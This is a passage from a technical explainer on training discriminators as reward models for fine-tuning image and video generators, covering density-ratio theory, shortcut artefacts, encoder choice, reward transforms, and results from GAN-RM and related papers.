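s(x) = 2 · p_base(x) · W(x)

and a discriminator that separates winners from ordinary outputs has the ideal logit log(2W(x)). It ranks outputs exactly by how often they win, although it never sees which rival each winner beat. But since W(x) cannot exceed 1, the logit cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69, and at λ = 1 no output becomes more than twice as common. Winning a vote between two poor images doesn't make an image good, and Chen and colleagues show examples from Pick-a-Pic v2, a large collection of such votes, in which the preferred image still has visible defects.

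Something similar works for text. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose between two answers, and discarded the rejected ones. They trained language models on the chosen answers, either by ordinary supervised training or by methods that also compare the chosen answers with the model's own. On new pairs, models trained with the comparison methods gave the chosen answers higher probability than the rejected ones, while models trained with supervised training favoured the rejected ones. Li and colleagues take this as support for their view that preferences are implicit in demonstrations. But people had already preferred every answer in the training data to an alternative. The experiment shows that a model can learn those preferences from the chosen answers alone, but not how much preference there is in demonstrations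 that nobody has selected.

Chen and colleagues compared three of these sources by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the same way on professional photographs, on images from Pick-a-Pic v2, and on generated images that had attracted many reactions on Civitai, a site for sharing such images. HPSv3 and ImageReward predict human preference, and DeQA rates technical image quality. Higher is better on all the measures.

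| Positive set | HPSv3 | ImageReward | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | 5.98 | 0.16 | 3.70 |
| Professional photographs | 7.33 | 0.38 | 3.96 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 7.85 | 0.67 | 3.68 |
| Popular Civitai images | 8.67 | 0.74 | 4.01 |

Both sets of generated images beat the photographs on predicted preference, which is at odds with the paper's recommendation of real data. Votes and reactions may record what people like more directly than a photographer's portfolio does. The preference models may also have learned mainly from comparisons between generated images, and so reward the look of such images. Pictures made by a similar generator may also be easier for the generator to imitate. On DeQA, the photographs did better than Pick-a-Pic, whose images left technical quality about the same. Chen and colleagues first trained the generator itself, serving as the reward model, to distinguish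 the positives from its own samples, and then paired the positives with degraded copies. The image sets could rank differently with a separate discriminator that stays fixed during fine-tuning.

They also found that going from 256 to 512 photographs helped but that adding more did little, and concluded that quality matters more than quantity. This is plausible, but if the larger sets also took photographs in order of PickScore, each addition lowered the set's average score, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of quality.

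### The positives must be better than the outputs

Whatever their source, the positives help only if they are better on average than what the generator already makes. Let u(x) be how good a person considers output x. With an ideal discriminator and λ = 1, fine-tuning changes the generator's distribution from p_base to s, so the average of u over its outputs becomes the average over the positives. If the positives are worse on average than the generator's original outputs, even successful training makes the generator worse.

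With a better generator that already makes 95% of its images sharp, the same editor's picks give a sharp image a reward of log(0.9/0.95) = −0.05 and a blurred one log(0.1/0.05) = 0.69, so the reward favours blur. The editor's taste has not changed, so the selection part for a sharp image is still 1.10. But the correction part has fallen to log(0.3/0.95) = −1.15, because it penalises the generator for making sharp images far more often than they appear in the data.

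In this situation it is better to drop the correction. Training the discriminator to distinguish the editor's picks from the whole collection, without any generated images, leaves only the selection part. At λ = 1, this raises the share of sharp images from 95% to above 99%. This method requires a record of the images the editor passed over as well as those picked, which is close to collecting labels.

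For text, models had surpassed some human references by 2020. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Judges preferred the models' summaries to the human references in 61% of comparisons, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). Those references would therefore have been bad positive examples for the models. On news articles, which the models were not specifically trained to summarise, their summaries were not quite as good as the references, so the models could still have learned something from human-written positive examples.

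The condition therefore depends on the generator as much as on the examples. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators compared several models' summaries with human ones. GPT-3's summaries won 19% of the comparisons, and those of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, won 35%. A model fine-tuned on summaries that it had revised in response to written feedback won 51%, give or take 5 points. Human summaries would have been useful positives for GPT-3 but nearly useless for the last model. Pu, Gao and Wan later found in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) that evaluators clearly preferred large language models' summaries to human-written ones across several kinds of summarisation.

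Positives that are better on average can still be worse in some ways. For example, human references may be more accurate than the model's summaries but worse written, and a discriminator will then reward both accuracy and clumsy writing. Winners of votes among the generator's own outputs are the safest positives in this respect, because they beat a random output at least half the time, whatever the voters' taste. Positives from people, other models or older versions of the generator don't have this guarantee.

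A developer can easily check whether the positives are better than the generator's output by showing people 100 of them, each next to the generator's output for the same prompt and in random order, and asking which they prefer. If people choose the positives about half the time, the reward can bring little overall improvement, and if they choose them clearly less often, it will probably do harm. It also helps to ask separately about the qualities that matter, such as accuracy and style, and to repeat the check whenever the generator improves.

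### Yes-or-no labels against rankings

A discriminator learns from single examples with a yes-or-no label, whereas a preference model learns from ranked pairs. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) compared language models trained to imitate good examples, to discriminate between good and bad examples, and to rank examples by preference. Ranked preferences did much better than imitation, and the advantage often grew with model size. Binary discrimination did about as well as imitation and improved with size at a similar rate.

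The comparison is weaker evidence against discriminators than it looks, because it mixes the form of the label with the kind of task. The binary tasks had right and wrong answers, such as whether a piece of code works, so there was no finer ordering for a ranking to teach. Askell and colleagues also tried both forms as a preliminary stage of training, on public data that already carried votes or edits: Stack Exchange, Reddit, and Wikipedia changes that other editors had reversed. At this stage, binary discrimination prepared the model better than ranking did for learning human preferences afterwards.

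Later work suggests that the weakness of binary labels is mostly that they require more data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a toy-dataset experiment in which a reward model trained on yes-or-no feedback on unrelated conversations had to rank answers within the same conversation. It did somewhat worse than a model trained on ranked pairs, but the gap shrank as the data grew and became marginal beyond 100,000 samples.

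A likely reason for the gap is that the two answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. If a topic tends to annoy users, it counts against both answers equally and doesn't affect the comparison. A model trained on single answers needs data to learn which topics annoy people before it can tell which answers do. The same reasoning favours using the same prompts for positives and negatives. But the result carries over only in part, because those users were judging quality, whereas a discriminator's labels record only where an example came from. If the positives are not better than the negatives, more data will not make these labels a measure of quality.

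### What choices can reveal about preferences

Even knowing every choice people make would not be enough to determine what they prefer. Ng and Russell, who set out the modern form of this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every choice is then equally good. Many less trivial rewards fit equally well. They proposed adding criteria for choosing among the candidates, such as favouring simpler rewards and those that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

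In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that simplicity is not enough to infer what people want if they may be irrational. Behaviour then depends on both what someone wants and how they turn wants into actions, and neither is known. Suppose a photographer keeps uploading blurred pictures. Her uploads would be the same whether she liked blur and acted on that competently, hated blur and reliably did the opposite of what she wanted, or wanted nothing in particular and uploaded out of habit.

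The silly accounts cannot be ruled out as more complicated than the realistic one. Given any program that predicts her behaviour, it takes only a few more lines of code to describe her as a perfectly rational agent with the reward "do what this program predicts". Reversing both the reward and the rationality adds another line or two. A realistic account, with her actual tastes and a list of her biases, is probably longer than either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one must add assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

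Kokotajlo (2019) replied that the same argument would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, since complexity can always be shifted from one to the other, yet physicists use simplicity successfully. His reply has some force if the shortest program that predicts a person already works by computing what she wants and how she errs. The silly accounts would then have to contain the realistic one, making them slightly longer. But nobody knows whether human behaviour has such a short description, and a difference of a few lines of code is weak support for a conclusion about what people value.

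Most practical methods make the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe as close in form to their own method, assumes that behaviour becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. The rule p∗ ∝ p_base · exp(λr) has the same form, and once p_base and λ are fixed, it gives exactly one reward for each data distribution, up to a constant. The reward is unique only because of this assumption, and photographers did not produce the data by starting from a particular image generator and adjusting its output to their taste. A different generator would give a different reward, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

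The selection part is easier to interpret because an editor starts from a collection and chooses from it, but a discriminator estimates only the chance that an image was kept. On a site such as Civitai, that chance may depend on who posted the image and when, as well as on how much people liked it. A discriminator cannot separate these causes unless the developer first controls for some of them, for instance by comparing images posted in the same week by people with similar followings.

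The ambiguity matters less for fine-tuning at λ = 1 than at λ = 10. At λ = 1 the aim is to reproduce the positives' distribution, which doesn't require separating the editor's tastes from accidents of selection, because the generator copies both in their original proportions. At λ = 10 the reward exaggerates both, so if half of the editor's bias towards landscapes was an accident, the generator will amplify that half as much as the half that reflects taste.

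## Training the discriminator and turning its output into a reward

Training the discriminator takes little compute, but it is easy to get wrong. The discriminator can use any consistent difference between the positives and the generator's samples to tell them apart, including differences that nobody would want to reward. Most of the work therefore goes into removing these unwanted differences before training and limiting the discriminator's input.

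### The procedure

The negatives should come from the generator that the developer wants to fine-tune, with the same mix of classes or prompts as the positives, so that differences in subject cancel. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also give the class to the head, the small network that turns features into a logit:

logit(x, y) = u · h(x) + e(y) · h(x) + b(y)

Here y is the class, and h(x) condenses the image's features into 512 numbers. The weights u apply to every class, while the weights e(y) and the constant b(y) belong to one class. If owls are more common among the real images than among the generated ones, the difference mostly ends up in b(y). This is harmless because a generator that makes whichever class the user requests can't raise its reward by switching classes. Liu and colleagues were less careful about this with GAN-RM, using random prompts for the negatives without matching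 them to the 500 positives. For general image quality, however, both the prompts and the positives came from JourneyDB, so the subjects should at least be similar on average.

The optimal policy also depends on how the negatives are sampled. If the generator uses classifier-free guidance and so samples from a guided distribution p_guided, the discriminator estimates log(q/p_guided). If the KL penalty still uses the unguided p_base, the optimal policy at λ = 1 is the normalized p_base · q/p_guided instead of q.

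Real and generated examples also need the same file history. Photographs usually reach a dataset as JPEG files, which are compressed in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and have faint traces at the block edges. A generator's output has no such traces until someone saves it as a JPEG. Real and generated images should therefore go through the same cropping, resizing and compression. Beltran-Velez and colleagues keep both kinds of image in the form the generator works in. If that form is a compressed representation, the photographs seem to pass through the same decoder as the samples, which would prevent the discriminator from using the decoder's traces to tell them apart. Music should be matched on sample rate, file format, loudness and duration. For text, length matters most, although habits of style are harder to equalise.

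The frozen encoder then converts every image into features. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use DINOv2 by default, which outputs one vector for the whole image and one for each small patch. They keep only the whole-image vector. Mao and colleagues apply a single head to the whole-image vector and a random selection of patch vectors, then add the scores with fixed weights, so that local texture also affects the reward.

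The head is then trained by ordinary logistic regression. Beltran-Velez and colleagues train for up to 10,000 steps and replace their stock of real and generated images every 200 steps. Every 50 steps they test the head on a held-out set, and they stop early if 15 tests in a row show no improvement. A developer needs held-out images to tell whether the discriminator has learned what photographs look like or has just memorised the ones it trained on. The developer can also use them to check calibration. For example, of the images to which the discriminator gives about an 80% chance of being real, about 80% should be real.

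Liu and colleagues add a step because they have only 500 positives. They score more samples with the trained discriminator, relabel the best ones as partly positive (lower-ranked samples get smaller labels), and train again on the enlarged set. The extra data may help the head generalise, but the new labels are based on the discriminator's first predictions, so its logit no longer estimates the density ratio between the positives and the generator's samples.

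### Why high accuracy does not make a good reward

A discriminator's accuracy depends only on whether its probability falls on the correct side of one half, but a reward requires the probability itself to be right and to depend on differences worth correcting. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90% of real hands and 60% of generated hands are well formed. Suppose also that 99% of generated images contain a faint grid that nobody would notice, and that 1% of photographs contain a similar pattern by chance. A discriminator could reach 99% accuracy using only the grid, compared with 65% using only the hands.

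If the grid and the hands are independent, the ideal logit is the sum of a hands term and a grid term. The hands term is 1.79 higher for a well-formed hand than for a malformed one, as before, and the grid term is 9.19 higher for an image without the grid than for one with it. In theory, then, the grid does no damage, and perfect fine-tuning at λ = 1 would correct both faults.

In practice, the grid interferes with both discriminator training and fine-tuning. Each example changes the discriminator in proportion to the gap between its label (1 for real, 0 for generated) and the predicted probability. At the start of training this gap is 0.5. Once the discriminator has learned to use the grid, the average gap is about 0.02, so the signal for learning more about hands is about 25 times weaker. During fine-tuning, removing a grid then raises the reward five times as much as repairing a hand.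 A developer who stops after a few thousand steps may get images with no grid but the same bad hands.

Beltran-Velez and colleagues found that an accurate discriminator does not necessarily provide a useful reward. They fine-tuned REPA, the ImageNet generator, against four discriminators. Two were small heads on frozen DINOv2 features, one linear and one with two extra layers. For the third, they trained DINOv2 further along with the head, and for the fourth, they trained the same architecture from random weights. The discriminator trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy on held-out images but gave the worst result of the four. The two small heads performed about equally well, and at λ = 1 without extra regularisation, both beat the version in which DINOv2 was also trained to spot generated images.

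The comparison favors the frozen heads because it used the Fréchet distance in DINOv2's own features. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also show sample images from the different versions, but a distance in another encoder's features would have been a fairer test of the discriminator trained from scratch.

A discriminator may rely on artefacts unrelated to the properties of interest. This problem is well known among people who build detectors of AI-generated images. A detector trained on JPEG photographs and uncompressed generated images may learn to detect JPEG compression. Using that detector as a reward would push the generator to imitate compression damage. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, because compression traces really are more common in the data.

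A developer can test for this by resaving a few hundred held-out images at a different JPEG quality, or resizing them slightly and back, and comparing the logits before and after. If a change that people can't see moves the logit by as much as the typical difference between real and generated images, the reward depends largely on a shortcut. Checking calibration won't reveal this, because a discriminator that uses only the grid in the example can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its 99% predictions are right 99% of the time.

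### When the two distributions barely overlap

Even without shortcuts, a classifier estimates the density ratio badly when real and generated examples are too different. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred on m and −m. The true log ratio is 2m · x, so a classifier with a single weight can represent it exactly. The KL divergence between the curves is 2m².

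With m = 3, the divergence is 18 and about one example in 740 falls on the wrong side of zero. With m = 4, the divergence is 32 and about one example in 32,000 does. With m = 5, the divergence is 50 and the rate is about one in 3.5 million. With 1,000 examples of each kind and m = 4, most likely none falls on the wrong side, so training can lower the loss indefinitely by making the line steeper. The final slope then depends on when training stops and has little to do with the true value of 8. The logit therefore loses its natural scale, which is its main advantage as a reward.

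In experiments for *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), Rhodes and colleagues found that classifiers usually work well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). They call a larger gap a "density chasm". More data doesn't help much, since in their one-dimensional example the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

Their remedy is to construct intermediate distributions between the two, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and add up the logits. For the curves with m = 4, three evenly spaced intermediate curves would replace one divergence of 32 with four of 2 each. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) objects that each classifier trains on two neighbours but must later score examples from the original distributions, which may be unlike anything it was trained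 on. It proposes training a single classifier to distinguish all the distributions at once. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* instead maps both distributions into a feature space where they are closer. The mapping is invertible, so the ratio stays the same.

A frozen image encoder can also bring the two distributions closer in KL divergence, and cannot move them further apart, because processing never increases that divergence. But the encoder isn't invertible in any useful sense, so the discriminator estimates the density ratio of the features rather than of the images.

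It is unclear whether a density chasm explains the poor result of the discriminator trained from scratch. For two bell curves, 95% accuracy corresponds to m = 1.64 and a divergence of only 5.4, well within the range where classifiers work. If images behave at all similarly, a shortcut is the more likely explanation. But 95% is only this discriminator's accuracy, and a better one might have separated the images almost completely.

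### What a reward on features can correct

Write φ(x) for the features of image x, and p^φ for the distribution of features among the images from p. Beltran-Velez and colleagues prove that with an ideal discriminator on these features and λ = 1, the optimum is the solution to

minimise KL(p ‖ p_base) subject to p^φ = q^φ

In other words, fine-tuning makes the smallest change to the generator, measured by KL, that gives its images the same distribution of features as the data. The proof rests on splitting the divergence in two:

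KL(p ‖ p_base) = KL(p^φ ‖ p_base^φ) + average of KL(p(x|z) ‖ p_base(x|z))

The average is over feature values z, and p(x|z) is the distribution of images with features z. The constraint fixes the first term. The second is zero only if images with the same features keep the same probabilities relative to each other. The reward meets this condition because it gives identical scores to images with identical features.

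Suppose the encoder registers hands but not the faint grid, and that the grid appears in 30% of the generator's images with well-formed hands and 50% of those with malformed ones. Fine-tuning raises the share of well-formed hands from 60% to 90%, as intended. The share of images with the grid falls from 38% to 32%, but only because the grid is less common in images with well-formed hands. The reward doesn't penalise the grid itself, even if no photograph contains it. Anything the encoder doesn't register has no direct effect on the reward, whether it is a harmless artefact or a real fault. The developer wants this for a grid that nobody notices, but it could be a serious limitation for illegible small print or the wrong number of spider legs.

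A linear head can narrow the correction further, because it responds only to differences in average features. If the real and generated images of a class have the same average features, its best logit is the same for every image, even if one set is more varied than the other. A generator that draws every owl in the same pose could therefore go uncorrected if that pose were close to the average. The head with two extra layers can detect differences in variety, but its results were similar. This suggests that the linear head's limitation did little harm for REPA, at least by Fréchet distance, which measures spread as well as averages.

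Beltran-Velez and colleagues also bound the error left by imperfect training. For any bounded function of the features, the error is at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from stopping fine-tuning short of the optimum and shrinks as fine-tuning improves. The second comes from the discriminator's error in estimating the ratio, which longer fine-tuning does not reduce.

### How much depends on the encoder

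To compare encoders, Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained a linear head on each one and fine-tuned REPA against that head at λ = 1. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, SigLIP was trained to match images with captions, and Inception is the older classification network used to compute the usual FID. The table gives Fréchet distances, where lower is better. Each column uses a different feature space, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

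| Encoder behind the reward | Distance in DINOv2 features | Distance in DINOv3 features | Distance in SigLIP features | Distance in Inception features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base generator) | 159 | 63.7 | 31.2 | 6.43 |
| DINOv2 | 58.3 | 29.4 | 14.3 | 2.14 |
| DINOv3 | 63.2 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 3.02 |
| SigLIP | 87.1 | 38.8 | 16.1 | 2.34 |
| Inception | 151 | 62.0 | 29.9 | 5.68 |

In the table, only the rewards built on the two DINO encoders do best on their own encoder's features. The DINOv2 reward beats the SigLIP reward even on SigLIP's features, and all three newer encoders beat Inception on Inception's. The improvements therefore carry over to encoders that weren't used in the reward, which makes it less likely that the generator only learned to score well on one network's features. However, the table's ranking does not fully hold under kernel distance, another measure of the gap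 between two sets of features. By that measure, the SigLIP reward did better than the DINOv2 reward in Inception's feature space.

The Inception reward barely improved results on any measure. Beltran-Velez and colleagues suspect that a network trained only to classify does not represent perceptual structure in a form that a linear head can use. A stronger λ and some regularisation narrowed the gap but did not close it.

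All this supports the objection that the reward contains knowledge from outside the generator's data. DINOv2's developers trained it without labels or captions, but on about 142 million images, over 100 times as many as ImageNet contains. They gathered most of these images from the web by searching for pictures similar to those in curated collections, including ImageNet. This extra knowledge may matter a great deal. The discriminator trained from scratch learned only from ImageNet and the generator's samples, and Inception learned to classify ImageNet's photographs. Each came last in its comparison. RAE, a generator that works directly in DINOv2's feature space, gained the least from the DINOv2 reward at λ = 1, with its distance in those features falling only from 37 to 30. But it also started closest to the data, so there was less to correct.

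The weak encoders also had different training objectives, so these results don't prove that the number of outside images is what matters. The natural test would be a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet alone. If it did nearly as well as DINOv2, the reward would come from the generator's own data. If it did badly, the method would be better described as transferring knowledge from one pretrained network to another, and developers in fields without a good encoder should expect much less from it.

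### Smoothing the reward

Adjoint matching uses the slope of the reward, which is how the logit changes when the pixels of a finished image change slightly. A discriminator can output good probabilities and still have erratic slopes, so Beltran-Velez and colleagues sometimes add an R1 penalty, borrowed from GAN training, to the discriminator's loss. The penalty is proportional to the squared slope of the discriminator's output at real images, where the slope is taken with respect to the pixels by backpropagating through the frozen encoder.

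At λ = 1, every strength of R1 penalty that Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried made the result worse. At λ = 10 without the penalty, the generator collapsed onto a narrow range of high-scoring images. A small penalty prevented this and gave a better result than λ = 1 with no penalty. They conclude that R1 acts as a stabiliser when λ is large.

The penalty may simply flatten the reward, which would fit both results. If it halved every logit, λ = 10 would act like λ = 5, and λ = 1 would act like λ = 0.5, which is too weak to bring the model all the way to the data distribution. Some of the benefit at λ = 10 may therefore come from a weaker reward rather than a smoother one. Either way, the reward at λ = 10 with the penalty is not ten times the log density ratio.

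### Choosing which output to use

Developers have used several outputs of a discriminator as the reward. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use the logit, while Liu and colleagues use the probability D. Another option, familiar from adversarial imitation learning, is −log(1 − D). Mao and colleagues use the raw score of a head trained with a hinge loss, which stops penalising real examples once their score exceeds 1 and generated examples once their score falls below −1.

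Each output implies a different target for fine-tuning. Write ρ for q(x)/p_base(x), so that an ideal discriminator gives D = ρ/(1 + ρ). The logit is then log ρ, and at λ = 1 the target is q, as before. For the third option, 1 − D = 1/(1 + ρ), so the reward is log(1 + ρ), and at λ = 1 the target is

p_base(x) · (1 + q(x)/p_base(x)) / 2 = (p_base(x) + q(x)) / 2

Fine-tuning produces an equal mixture of the old generator's distribution and the data distribution. It therefore moves the generator only halfway toward the data and makes no output less than half as common as before.

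With the hinge loss, a score s between −1 and 1 at a given x contributes q(x) · (1 − s) + p_base(x) · (1 + s) to the loss. This is linear in s, so it is smallest at s = 1 if x is more common in the data and at s = −1 if x is more common among the samples. The ideal hinge score therefore indicates which distribution is larger at x, but not by how much. Real heads are too limited to fit such an abrupt step, so they produce intermediate scores, but these don't estimate the log ratio.

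The table applies these formulas to the earlier examples, in which 60% of the generator's hands are well formed and 40% of its scenes are outdoors.

| Reward | Ideal value | Well-formed hands at λ = 1 (data: 90%) | Outdoor scenes at λ = 1 (data: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | log ρ | 90% | 50% |
| Probability D | ρ/(1 + ρ) | 69% | 42% |
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + ρ) | 75% | 45% |
| Hinge score | 1 or −1 | 92% | 83% |

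The hinge score penalises a slight shortage of outdoor scenes as heavily as a large excess of malformed hands, so it badly overcorrects the scenes. The probability undercorrects both, but a larger λ partly makes up for this. At λ = 4.5, it gives 90% well-formed hands and 51% outdoor scenes, almost exactly the data's proportions. However, because the probability can't fall below zero, it penalises outputs that are very rare in the data too little. With the same λ, a fault found in 10% of the samples and 0.1% of the data would still appear in about 1% of images after fine-tuning.

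The choice between the logit, D and −log(1 − D) doesn't matter if the developer uses only the order of the scores, because all three rise together. For example, Liu and colleagues generate ten images per prompt and use the best and the worst as a training pair for DPO. Any of the three scores would give the same pair.

Group normalisation also removes many of these differences, but it creates a new problem. Mao and colleagues fine-tune with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which generates a group of outputs for each prompt, 16 in their case, and converts each reward R into

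A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean is harmless because it removes only a constant for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect. But when all the outputs for a prompt are about equally good, this division makes the discriminator's small errors look as large as real differences in quality.

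For a reward with only two values, the normalised gap between them is 1/√(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of outputs with the higher value, so the gap doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. At the start, it is 2.04 for both the hands and the scenes, although their logits differ by 1.79 and 0.41, and any of the four outputs in the table would give the same number. The gap grows as the generator improves, reaching 3.33 when 90% of the outputs have the higher value. If the groups are large and λ is 1, the KL penalty never offsets the gap, and the calculation ends with 100% well-formed hands and 100% outdoor scenes. A smaller λ can stop it earlier, but the developer has to find that value by trial. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation would keep the logit's scale, so the target at λ = 1 would still be the data distribution.

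## Fine-tuning an image generator against a fixed reward

A reward model only scores images, so the developer still has to use those scores to get better images. The method that takes the least compute is to generate several images for each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the generator unchanged. With more compute, the developer can fine-tune the generator on these top-scoring images, or on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring images. Reinforcement learning usually takes the most compute because the generator has to keep producing new images as it changes, but it can use the size and gradient of the reward as well as the order of the scores.

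### Keeping the best of ten

Write F(x) for the share of the generator's outputs that score below x. If no two outputs tie, the best of n samples has the distribution

n · p_base(x) · F(x)^(n−1)

Keeping the best of n images makes no output more than n times as common, and only the order of the scores matters. Even with a perfect reward, selection therefore can't match the size of a shift to the size of the difference in reward. The generator from the earlier example draws 60% of hands well, so all ten images for a prompt have malformed hands only about once in 10,000 prompts. If the score depended only on hands, keeping the best of ten would raise the share of well-formed hands to 99.99%, compared with 90% in the data. If it depended only on whether the scene is outdoors, the share of outdoor scenes would rise from 40% to 99.4%, although they make up half the data and their reward is only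 0.41 higher. Real scores depend on many properties at once, so the shift in any one is usually much smaller.

Liu and colleagues tested this with GAN-RM, their discriminator trained on 500 images from JourneyDB. They used GAN-RM to rank ten images per prompt from two open text-to-image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor SDXL. On average, images that GAN-RM ranked higher also scored better on FID and on three reward models trained on human preferences.

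When GAN-RM relabels its best new samples as partly positive, the sample at rank r gets the label e^(−αr), where α controls how fast the labels fall with rank. Retraining on these labels raised the average ImageReward score of the selected images from 0.048 to 0.071. Averaging several checkpoints of the reward model gave 0.067, so the self-assigned labels added little beyond that.

Selection can also test a reward with little compute. If people see no difference between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked images for the same prompts, fine-tuning on those scores is unlikely to help. As a permanent solution, selection takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate ten images for each one a user receives.

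### Training on the winners

Fine-tuning requires that computation only once. For image quality, Liu and colleagues built 20,000 pairs, each containing the best and worst of ten images generated for one prompt. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating the images took 24 hours on four GPUs, and training took two hours.

The simpler version trains the generator on the winners alone with its ordinary loss. The other uses DPO, which removes the reward model from the formula for preferences. At the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the reward equals (1/λ) · log(p(x)/p_base(x)) plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

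P(a preferred to b) = σ( (1/λ) · [log(p(a)/p_base(a)) − log(p(b)/p_base(b))] )

so the developer can fit p to the pairs directly. Diffusion models don't provide log p(x), and the version of DPO for them, Diffusion-DPO, substitutes how accurately the model removes noise from the image.

Disagreement among human voters limits how far apart the fitted probabilities should be. GAN-RM's labels set no such limit because they always favor its top-ranked image, so a wider gap always fits them better. How far the generator moves then depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

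The table compares these methods with Diffusion-DPO trained on about a million human votes from Pick-a-Pic. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for everything else.

| Generator and method | FID | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unchanged | 72.06 | −0.040 | 19.460 | 0.277 | 0.698 |
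| Diffusion-DPO, human votes | 68.15 | 0.180 | 19.869 | 0.281 | 0.709 |
| GAN-RM, best of ten | 68.51 | 0.072 | 19.650 | 0.282 | 0.703 |
| GAN-RM, trained on winners | 64.98 | 0.217 | 19.980 | 0.284 | 0.720 |
| GAN-RM, DPO | 63.61 | 0.240 | 20.032 | 0.281 | 0.710 |
| SDXL, unchanged | 62.83 | 0.790 | 21.235 | 0.293 | 0.744 |
| Diffusion-DPO, human votes | 63.24 | 1.033 | 21.628 | 0.301 | 0.765 |
| GAN-RM, best of ten | 62.05 | 0.890 | 21.311 | 0.297 | 0.753 |
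| GAN-RM, trained on winners | 61.74 | 0.915 | 21.275 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
| GAN-RM, DPO | 61.95 | 0.893 | 21.305 | 0.296 | 0.753 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM with DPO matched or beat Diffusion-DPO on every measure. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO did better on everything except FID, and its gain in ImageReward was about twice as large as GAN-RM's. FID is the least convincing measure because its reference images came from JourneyDB, as did GAN-RM's positive examples. PickScore similarly favours Diffusion-DPO, because both were trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. Neither method was trained on ImageReward, where GAN-RM scored higher on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Diffusion-DPO scored higher on SDXL.

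The most likely reason for the difference is that SDXL's images were already closer to the positives, so training against GAN-RM could improve them less. Votes on pairs of images can still distinguish good images from better ones at that level. If this explanation is right, 500 positives can replace a million votes for a weak generator but not for a strong one, unless the developer finds better positives.

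The DPO rows also overstate what a fixed reward can do, because Liu and colleagues report those FIDs after three rounds of training, with the reward model retrained in each round. After one round, FID was 66.20 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 62.36 for SDXL, both still better than Diffusion-DPO's.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator fine-tuned on the winners scored 0.217 on ImageReward, compared with 0.072 for best-of-ten selection. This is also odd, because a generator that imitated the winners perfectly would only match selection, and the distillation experiments described earlier suggest it should fall short. Repeated rounds could explain the difference, and so could classifier-free guidance. If the winners came from guided sampling, fine-tuning on them and then applying guidance again would strengthen its effect. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen samples would show how much of the gain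 is unrelated to the reward.

In a user study with 50 prompts, 14 volunteers preferred the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with DPO to the original in 74.4% of comparisons. That is more than three standard errors above 50%, even if we count each prompt as a single observation. The study did not include Diffusion-DPO, so it does not show whether 500 positives are as good as a million votes.

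### Video and safety

For video, Liu and colleagues trained the reward on 500 stock-footage clips and generated three videos for each of 5,000 prompts with VideoCrafter2, an open video generator. Training VideoCrafter2 on the best and worst video for each prompt raised its score on VBench, a set of automatic video-quality tests, from 80.44 to 81.38. VideoDPO, which builds its reward from many specialised vision models, reached 81.93. GAN-RM achieved nearly two thirds of VideoDPO's improvement with a much simpler reward. The distance between generated and real videos fell by about 4%, but the videos did slightly worse on LPIPS, a perceptual measure for which the paper treats higher as better.

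The safety experiment used 15,690 safe images as positives and the generator's outputs for 15,690 unsafe prompts as negatives. The two sets differed in subject, which is usually a flaw, but here the discriminator had to learn that difference. DPO reduced the probability of an inappropriate image from 42% to 18% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 51% to 17% for SDXL. Keeping the best of ten images reduced it only to 34% and 43%, respectively, perhaps because all ten were unsafe for some prompts.

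Liu and colleagues' numbers fit poorly with their description of image quality as preserved. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID against ordinary photographs rose from 110 to 118, and CLIPScore fell from 0.698 to 0.591. Some loss of CLIPScore is unavoidable if the prompts request unsafe content, because a safe image matches such a prompt less well. A developer would need to test the generator on harmless prompts alone to find out whether it also became worse at those.

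### How adjoint matching works

Beltran-Velez and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead. They expect methods that only select or reweight training images to keep some of the weaknesses of matching losses, though they acknowledge that this needs more testing. Their algorithm is adjoint matching, which Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) developed in *Adjoint Matching* for rewards based on human preferences. It needs the gradient of the reward, which can be calculated for a discriminator on a frozen encoder.

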